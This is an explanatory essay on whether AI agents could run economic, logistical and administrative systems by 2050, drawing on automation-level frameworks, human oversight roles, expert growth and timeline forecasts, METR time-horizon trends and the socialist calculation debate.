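# Could AI Run Economic and Logistical Systems by 2050, and Could People Still Oversee It?

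## What it means for AI to run a system

Economic and logistical systems are the arrangements by which a society makes goods, moves them, pays for them and keeps records of them. People have long handed parts of this work to machines, and artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range of work that machines can take on. Since about 2023, developers have been building AI agents, which are AI systems that can pursue a task over many steps and act through software or machines as well as answer questions. Whether such systems could run large parts of the economy by 2050, and whether people could still oversee them, depends a good deal on what "run" means. A person who says that AI runs a warehouse may mean only that robots carry the boxes, or may mean that software picks the suppliers and no manager can overrule it.

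The question covers three domains. Logistics means buying, storing and moving goods, from a factory's order for parts to a parcel at a door. Computing means operating data centres, networks and the programs on them, which includes installing and configuring software, watching for faults and repairing them. Administration is the office work through which companies and governments apply rules and spend money, such as payroll, hiring, purchasing, tax assessment and benefit claims. AI agents are already used in computing and administration. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that operating software made up 21% of sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in April 2026, up from 14% the previous October. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents, 11 of which their makers advertise for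 automating business work such as personnel, sales, customer support and IT.

### How a language model becomes an agent

The core of a present-day agent is a large language model, a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. On its own, the model only produces text and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) explains how it can act. The model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool, such as a database search or a command to a computer, and an ordinary program carries out the request. The program adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating the cycle until the task ends. This program, which engineers call the harness, also supplies memory. *Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes notes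 on preferences and past decisions that go back into the model's input at the next session. The harness also enforces permissions. An office agent that restocks printer paper might use tools to check stock and compare suppliers, then stop before the purchase because it lacks permission to spend money. That limit is set in conventional software outside the model, where people can read and change it.

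### Four kinds of control

Running a system means making the decisions that keep it working. A decision here is any choice, by a person or a program, that changes what the system does next. Control of a system comes in four kinds. The first is carrying out actions, such as opening a valve, moving a pallet or sending a payment. The second is making routine operating decisions about which action comes next, such as which pallet to move or when to restart a failed server. The third is allocating scarce resources, such as trucks, computing time or a budget, among competing uses. The fourth is choosing goals, which means deciding what the system is for and what counts as doing well, such as cheap delivery or fast delivery.

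*Automation in the Cockpit* (1984) used a grid to combine three arrangements (pilot only, computer only and a blend of the two) with three types of goal (for the mission, for a function and for a single task). Its design philosophy was that pilot and computer should pursue the mission goals together. The same kind of grid shows how a system can be fully automatic in one respect and run by people in another.

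| System | Carrying out actions | Routine operating decisions | Allocating resources | Choosing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Machine | Machine | Hardly arises | Householder |
| Power-station dispatch | Plant equipment and staff | Software, with a dispatcher's approval | Part of the same calculation | Regulators and grid members |
| Warehouse routing | People or robots | Software | Software, within managers' limits | Managers |
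| Automated trading desk | Software | Software | Software, within risk limits | Owners |

A thermostat, which needs no AI, runs a home's heating for years without help. Few people would say it has taken control of the home, because the householder sets the temperature and can change it.

Dispatch software is harder to classify. PJM, which operates the electricity grid in a large part of the eastern United States, uses a program that calculates every five minutes how much each power station should generate. In simplified form, the program picks outputs pᵢ that minimise the total cost Σcᵢpᵢ, where cᵢ is the price at which station i offers its power. Chen's *Security Constrained Economic Dispatch (SCED) Overview* lists the constraints: supply must match demand, some capacity must stay in reserve, the transmission network must stay secure, and no station may leave its output range or change its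 output faster than its equipment allows. The same calculation makes the routine decision and allocates the resource, so these two kinds of control are not always separate.

The dispatcher's role is small but real. PJM (2020) told the federal energy regulator that a dispatcher had to approve each solution by hand, which gave operators the flexibility to deal with fast-changing conditions and meet reliability standards. The same filing listed automatic approval among PJM's long-term reforms. *Education*, a PJM training presentation (Shah, 2024), puts the computing time at about a minute and a half and the review at about two minutes. In its example of what can go wrong, the program sets a solar farm's output at 100 megawatts to relieve an overloaded line, but the farm can produce only 50. The overload disappears in the program's model but persists on the real line, so a dispatcher has to order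 another station to help.

What the program minimises is set by rules, not by the operators at the console, and changing those rules can take more than a year. When PJM set out to change how dispatch results feed into prices, a committee began work in June 2019, the members voted, and the proposal reached the regulator at the end of July 2020.

In many warehouses, software works out which shelf to visit next and a person does the walking and lifting. Automation therefore does not always take over the four kinds of control in order from lowest to highest.

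On an automated trading desk, programs place and size orders and move money between strategies faster than anyone could approve these actions. The owners still choose the goal, but a goal such as "make money within these risk limits" can be met in many ways, and a program that learns from data may settle on one that nobody at the firm described. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) discusses a similar gap in a self-driving car, which can brake, merge and yield correctly but still miss the plan behind the trip, which is to get home safely rather than quickly. When a goal is vague, whoever or whatever fills in the details has some control over it.

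Programming agents offer a rough measure of how people and AI divide decisions. Anthropic used an AI classifier to sort the decisions in transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into planning (what to do and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, which commands to run). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent, and sometimes more than 100. The study covered only interactive sessions, and Anthropic describes other use as a substantial share of activity, so the human share across all use is probably lower.

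### Levels of automation, and people in, on and out of the loop

The standard vocabulary for describing how people and machines share work comes from undersea robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. In the condensed version that most engineers now cite, a computer at level 5 suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the action unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

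People also use three simpler terms alongside the scale. A person is in the loop when the system waits for their approval, as at level 5, on the loop when they watch and can intervene, as at level 6, and out of the loop when neither is true. These terms describe the person's formal role, not whether they have the understanding, time and authority to perform it.

Products on the market cover the full range of human involvement. In Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 agents, three ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as changing files or running commands, and four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Five offer a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Six business platforms let customers build agents that start work when triggered by an event, such as an incoming email, and often finish it with nobody involved. People still set those agents'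 triggers and limits beforehand, so a person may have designed the whole process without taking part in any individual action.

The ten levels handle that case badly. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers extended it to whole systems. With a small enough task, nearly any machine counts as fully autonomous. They also separate two meanings of autonomy, working without help and freedom from outside control. A Roomba vacuum cleaner can clean a room without help, but someone else may still decide when and where it cleans. The order of the levels is also doubtful. At level 3, which sounds like human control, the computer narrows the options to a few and the person picks one. But if the person has no other way to learn what the options were, the computer's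 filtering may matter more than the person's choice.

Most importantly, the scale leaves out who sets the goals, because every level assumes that the purpose of the step is already decided. An agent at level 10 that reorders paper within a fixed budget has less influence over an organisation than an agent at level 4 that only suggests, one proposal at a time, what the organisation should spend its money on. Later refinements did not fix this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied the levels separately to acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, but not to setting goals.

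Sheridan's wider work on supervision includes what people do before a machine acts. As Baum and colleagues summarise it, a supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer what to do, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not cover planning and teaching. Baum and colleagues argue that these two steps matter more for agents, since checking each of an agent's many small steps would defeat the purpose of using it. A person can instead set rules, limits and conditions for calling in a human before the agent starts, and revise them after inspecting what happened. Some researchers call this position "over the loop".

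A system's ability also does not determine its level of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. It describes an agent with fixed capabilities handling the same request, to explain the economic effects of generative AI, with the user in five different roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for large companies, rates what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. The capability rating informs the permission but does not determine it. A forecast that AI will be able to run a port therefore does not establish that people will let it do so.

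### Three measurable signs

One sign that AI runs a system is the share of decisions that take effect without a person's approval. New users of Claude Code let the agent work without asking them in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder. Cursor, which also makes programming agents, has a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews actions that need judgement, so software does part of the approving as well, and only about 7% of chats in that mode lead to any interruption of the user. But the share of unapproved decisions can understate the role of software. By this measure, PJM's dispatch in 2020 was entirely human because a dispatcher approved every solution, even though software had computed all of them. Decisions also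 need to be weighted by what is at stake, so that a thousand trivial file edits don't outweigh one large payment.

A second sign is how long a system works without intervention. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that unattended runs among the longest Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a hint that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that its Claude Opus 4.5 model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since the five hours are human working time and the 45 minutes are the agent's own. Duration also means little without the range of decisions involved,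 since a thermostat can run unattended for longer than any agent but only decides when to turn the heating on or off.

The third sign is whether people could replace the system if it stopped. PJM's dispatchers can order a single station up or down, but they could hardly redo the whole calculation by hand every five minutes. An organisation can test this by switching the AI off in a drill and recording how much of the normal work its staff keep up, and for how long. This difficulty is older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the usual practice of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, and *Research Needs for Human Factors* (National Research Council, 1983) described a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A poor result in the drill matters more if the system cannot safely pause. A trading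 desk that loses its programs can usually close its positions and wait, but a power grid must balance supply and demand continuously.

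## What forecasters expect by 2050

Forecasts about AI in 2050 mostly concern what it will be able to do and how it will change growth and employment, and few address who will make the decisions. Forecasts of capability are still relevant to whether AI could run economic systems, because AI must be able to do the work before people can usefully hand it over. Forecasts of employment are relevant because the number of people still working is a rough sign of how much they have handed over. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of experts, and the rest comes from a trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

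### Growth and work

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these surveys, which ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The team came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, which meant a lot of thought per answer but probably also helps explain why only about one in forty of the experts contacted ended up in the sample. Only two respondents came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates.

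Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI assists people and can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can work in any factory in the world. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

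On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median for the rapid scenario was lower, at 10%, and a quarter of them gave it 20% or more. Even the slow scenario assumes considerable progress, so it was only the closest available option for anyone who expected AI to stall.

The economic forecasts were for the United States. The table gives each group's medians, with the median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts in brackets. Growth is the annual average for 2045–2049. Participation is the share of adults who work or are looking for work, which was 62.6% in January 2025.

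| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth after rapid progress | Participation in 2050, all things considered | Participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 60% | 57.7% |

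The economists' 80% interval for labour force participation after rapid AI progress runs from 45.5% to 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The lower end would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. Karger and colleagues compare the economists' forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios, and attribute about 4 of the 7 percentage points in the median decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Ageing and other trends account for the rest.

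When asked to imagine AI that beats people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist still expects more than half of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050. In their written answers on participation, economists most often mentioned jobs lost to AI, workers retraining and moving to other jobs, demographic change, and past levels of participation. To explain why they expected only modest gains in growth, they most often said that general-purpose technologies spread unevenly and can take decades to raise productivity.

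Employment is a poor measure of how much control people have, though. In the warehouses described earlier, workers walk the routes that software sets. The economists also expected generative AI to assist with 40% of working hours by 2050, or 62% if AI progressed rapidly, up from about 3% in 2024. An assisted hour could involve a manager asking for a draft letter or approving whatever schedule the software proposes.

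Growth forecasts in a newer survey are somewhat higher. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced the survey, known as LEAP, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy make forecasts every month. In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* compares this with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The 5% is close to the AI experts' forecast in the earlier study and well above the economists' forecast. Since LEAP mixes the two professions and asked about more countries, the gap does not show that economists have changed their minds.

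### Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and growth disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this and came to the opposite conclusion. They split the total spread of the forecasts with a standard identity:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Y is an outcome, such as growth, and S is the AI scenario. The first term is the spread in Y that remains once the scenario is known, and the second is the spread that comes from not knowing it. Each term can be divided further into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the differences between forecasters.

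Economists' own uncertainty within a given scenario accounted for 75.3% of the variance in their growth forecasts for 2050. Disagreement about how much growth a given scenario would bring accounted for 19.4%, and disagreement about which scenario would arrive accounted for 0.3%. For labour force participation, disagreement about a given scenario's effect accounted for 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario would arrive accounted for 0.2%. Taken at face value, the economists' answers imply that learning today which scenario will come true in 2030 would remove only about 5% of the variance in their growth forecasts for 2050.

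The scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists may both imagine rapid progress until then, while one expects a plateau afterwards and the other expects rapid progress for another twenty years. The method counts this as a disagreement about economic effects, although it is about AI. The finding is therefore more secure for 2030, because the scenario and the outcome share that date. The corresponding growth figures for 2030 are 16.1% and 0.3%. Karger and colleagues mention other weaknesses. Respondents may have pictured different things under one label, such as brilliant software with clumsy robots, and the historical charts on the screen may have pulled their answers towards past trends. The sample may also have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme views.

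Forecasts that LEAP's members made in February 2026, in answer to similar questions, also support this conclusion. The members thought rapid progress was more likely than the main study's respondents had, but their economic forecasts hardly differed.

### Dates for AI that can do the work

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters in its eighth wave when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. For the forecast, AGI would count as having arrived when more than half of the panel agreed that such a system exists.

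The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is lower than 50%. Multiplying the two medians (0.8 × 0.5) gives about 40%, and the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

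The definition covers most of administration and computing, but in logistics it covers the planning and leaves out the lifting and driving. A system that costs five times as much as a person would also meet the definition, but few companies would want one for routine work.

A forecast of how a panel will answer can be mistaken for the probability of the event itself. LEAP's first report presented one result as a probability of rapid progress by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute reworded it after criticism. The result was a forecast of a vote share, in which the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, according to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. If everybody were sure that 23% would choose that scenario, they would put its chance of winning a majority at zero.

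In another LEAP question, closer to the idea of AI running an organisation, panellists forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Such a company might still rely on many contractors, so having few employees would not prove that AI was managing it.

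Individual forecasters differ more than the medians suggest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Part of the ten-year gap between the two dates exists because matching the best expert in a field is easier than automating all the work in it.

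In an older and larger survey, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked 2,778 AI researchers about advanced AI. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

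The dates are 69 years apart, although the two questions should have nearly the same answer. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Each researcher answered only one version, so nobody had to reconcile the two. The question about occupations also came after others about particular jobs, including which job would be the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who thinks of tasks in general. "Occupation" may also bring to mind responsibility, trust and licences, even though the question was only about feasibility.

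AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends reporting two points on the probability curve rather than one median year. Pooling the task and occupation versions of the question, it gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible. The researchers answered before AI agents were in wide use, so the dates are now mainly of historical interest. The effect of wording still matters, and LEAP's AGI date could shift in the same way if its question were about jobs rather than tasks.

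All of these dates concern what AI will be able to do. In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts about control, specifically whether AI systems in 2035 would be designed so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives. Of the 540 who answered, 56% said no. They were not a random sample, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT. Because they chose yes or no, the 56% is the share of respondents who said no, not a probability. Some may have said no because they expect companies to keep the controls for themselves, rather than because they expect AI to take over the decisions.

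### The length of tasks that agents can finish

Forecasters can also measure how well AI agents perform and extend the trend, instead of asking experts. The non-profit evaluator METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to that human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

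*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists how AI models' task horizons have grown. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) reports that the figure was up to 16 hours by May 2026, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

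If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings (16 × 2⁷ = 2,048). Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At seven months per doubling, seven doublings would take 49 months and end in mid-2030. At METR's estimate of 4.3 months for more recent models, they would take about 30 months and end in late 2028.

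The starting point is less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the dates above by about five to eight months.

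Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to work out how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the speed of past progress may have come from crossing that easy range.

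The doubling time could also shorten if AI speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs can explain much of it. If they are right, the pace depends on how long investors keep funding AI development.

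### From software tasks to an economy

An agent with a horizon of a working year on METR's tasks might still be unable to run a port for a year. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task. No task involves dealing with other agents, few require care with a scarce resource, and few punish a single mistake. Supply chains are nearly the opposite. A buyer negotiates with suppliers who have their own aims, trucks and warehouse space run short, and a wrong order may already be at sea by the time somebody notices it.

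METR's latest measurement addresses part of this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from a new set of tests, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a program can check the answer. A program can't check an organisation's choice of goals or the way it divides its budget like this.

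Figures from inside AI companies are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring the training of a model, but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Several months earlier, a model had reached a 50% success rate on METR's tasks that would take a person 16 hours.

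Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares AI time horizons on real work with estimates based on benchmark trends, both at 80% success. The horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, whereas a specialist in the exact area may finish up to ten times faster.

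The following table repeats the extrapolation to 2,000 hours from three starting points.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 4.3 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success, May 2026) | 7.0 | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 3.1 hours (METR's tasks, 80% success, May 2026) | 9.3 | late 2029 | late 2031 |
| 16 minutes (work at OpenAI, 80% success, October 2026) | 12.9 | mid-2031 | early 2034 |

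If the growth rate is the same, starting from real work instead of test tasks delays the forecast by only a few years. Naam's more serious objection is that the rate differs, and that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Even so, a horizon that started at 16 minutes and doubled every 22 months would reach 2,000 hours by the end of 2050. The extrapolation is weakest in assuming that growth will continue for another 24 years and carry over to work that nobody can score automatically.

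Reliability is a further problem. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will complete ten tasks in a row only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Marcus points out that there are no figures for 95% or 99% success. One would want those figures before leaving an agent in charge of a payroll or a rail timetable.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its ability. In an earlier forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that later occurred, and specialists gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, although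 one reader noted that this meant 5 of 15 problems.

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and within two months called this forecast much too conservative. LEAP's median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

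Forecasts about real work, by contrast, have sometimes overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, projected that agents would by now complete tasks several months long. Naam estimates that this is more than 100 times too long for research tasks inside AI companies. *AI 2027* had warned that test tasks and real tasks might differ a good deal.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, as Bazir reports on an AI news site. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude.

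This does not show that the 60% was wrong, because it takes many forecasts to check whether about 60% of the things given a 60% chance come true. The 20% for 2030 is more informative. If a rival panel had given 60% for the same date, the event would have been three times as likely on the rival's view. It should therefore triple the odds a reader gives the rival relative to LEAP, from even to three to one for someone who had thought them equally credible. That is a real change of opinion but far from conclusive. The event also resembles the other underestimates, because a computer can check a proof just as it can check a program. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to manage a hospital's purchasing.

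A good short-term forecasting record does not establish skill over decades. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. The end of 2050 is about thirty times as far away as the events those superforecasters judged.

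## Whether a computer could plan an economy

If AI can do most office work by 2050, someone or something will still have to coordinate the work of different offices, factories and depots. One possibility is a single computer that plans production for a whole economy. Economists discussed this idea long before AI agents existed, mostly in debates about socialism, and their arguments are still useful for working out what a planner would have to know and decide.

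### Prices, knowledge and equations

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that a state that owned every factory, mine and machine could not work out how to use them sensibly. Goods used in production would have no prices because nobody would buy or sell them, though consumer goods still would, since citizens could swap cigars for cigarettes. A proposed railway, for example, would make some transport cheaper but use up iron, coal, machines and labour. With money prices, an official can compare the savings with the cost. Without them, the official has only quantities in different units, such as tonnes of iron and hours of labour, and no common unit for comparing them.

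Some socialists proposed hours of labour as the common unit. Mises responded with an example of two products that each take ten hours of labour, including the labour that goes into their raw material. One uses twice as much of the material as the other. Labour accounting values the products equally, even if the material is scarce. Mises allowed one exception, an economy in which nothing ever changes, because it could keep repeating the last pattern a market had found.

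In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek moved the argument from prices to knowledge. Much of what matters in an economy is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-empty ship, an idle machine or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. This knowledge is scattered among many people and soon goes out of date. Statistics lose it because they lump together items that differ in location and quality. Some of it is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to put it into words.

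Prices let people act on knowledge they do not have. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users buy less, though hardly any of them know about the mine. Hayek added that even a single mind that knew everything would need something like prices. It could not rethink the whole economy after every small change, so it would attach a number to each scarce resource and consult those numbers instead.

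Economists had shown that a system of simultaneous equations could describe a socialist economy in equilibrium, but critics replied that nobody could solve thousands of equations. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who defended planning, proposed that planners find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In an essay published in 1967, he wrote that the answer to the critics had become much simpler ("so what's the trouble?"), since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a slow computing device whose wrong guesses cause gluts, shortages and business cycles, which a computer could avoid by correcting its wrong guesses before anyone acted on them.

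Lange conceded that some problems would exceed any computer's capacity, and that actual sales would have to confirm forecasts of what consumers wanted. His reply addresses the difficulty of solving the equations, but not the problem Hayek raised in 1945 of where the numbers in them come from.

### A plan small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a haulier has 100 lorry-hours and 80 worker-hours a day. A load of furniture is worth 3 and takes two lorry-hours and one worker-hour. A load of groceries is worth 2 and takes one of each. With x loads of furniture and y loads of groceries, the problem is to

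maximise 3x + 2y

subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 (lorry-hours) and x + y ≤ 80 (worker-hours),

where neither x nor y can be negative. Mathematicians call this a linear program, because the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. A best plan always lies at a corner of the region that the limits allow, so it is enough to compare the corners.

| Plan | Lorry-hours used | Worker-hours used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
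| 50 furniture, 0 groceries | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 0 furniture, 80 groceries | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 20 furniture, 60 groceries | 100 | 80 | 180 |

With one more lorry-hour, the best plan becomes 21 and 59 loads, worth 181. With one more worker-hour instead, it becomes 19 and 62 loads, also worth 181. Each resource therefore has a shadow price of 1, which is the gain from having one more unit of it. An optimiser can find these prices directly. If a lorry-hour costs λ and a worker-hour costs μ, every product in the best plan must be worth exactly what its resources cost:

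2λ + μ = 3 and λ + μ = 2, so λ = μ = 1.

No market set these prices, but the haulier can use them like market prices. A new job worth 4 that takes three lorry-hours and two worker-hours would use up resources worth 5, so the haulier can turn it down without solving the problem again. These are the numbers that Hayek's all-knowing mind would need. They also partly resolve Mises's objection, because they value lorries and labour in a common unit without any sale.

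These resource prices depend on the values given to the loads, 3 for furniture and 2 for groceries. If a load of furniture were worth 5, the best plan would be 50 loads of furniture and no groceries. A lorry-hour would then be worth 2.5, and a worker-hour would be worth nothing because 30 worker-hours would go unused. An optimiser can turn the values of final products into prices for resources, but somebody has to supply those values. The haulier gets them from what customers pay.

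### The computing cost

PJM's dispatch program, described earlier, solves a problem of roughly this kind every five minutes for part of a power grid. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated what it would take to do the same for a national economy. For the best methods known at the time, the guaranteed number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to

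(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m the number of limits and ε the error that the planner will tolerate. If m grows along with n, the work grows roughly as n^3.5.

Soviet planners in 1983 had about 12 million distinct products to plan for, down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoes. A good commercial program in 2012 could handle that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different variables. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion variables. The work grows as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so a thousand times as many variables means about 30 billion times as much work. If the original problem takes one second, this one takes roughly a thousand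 years.

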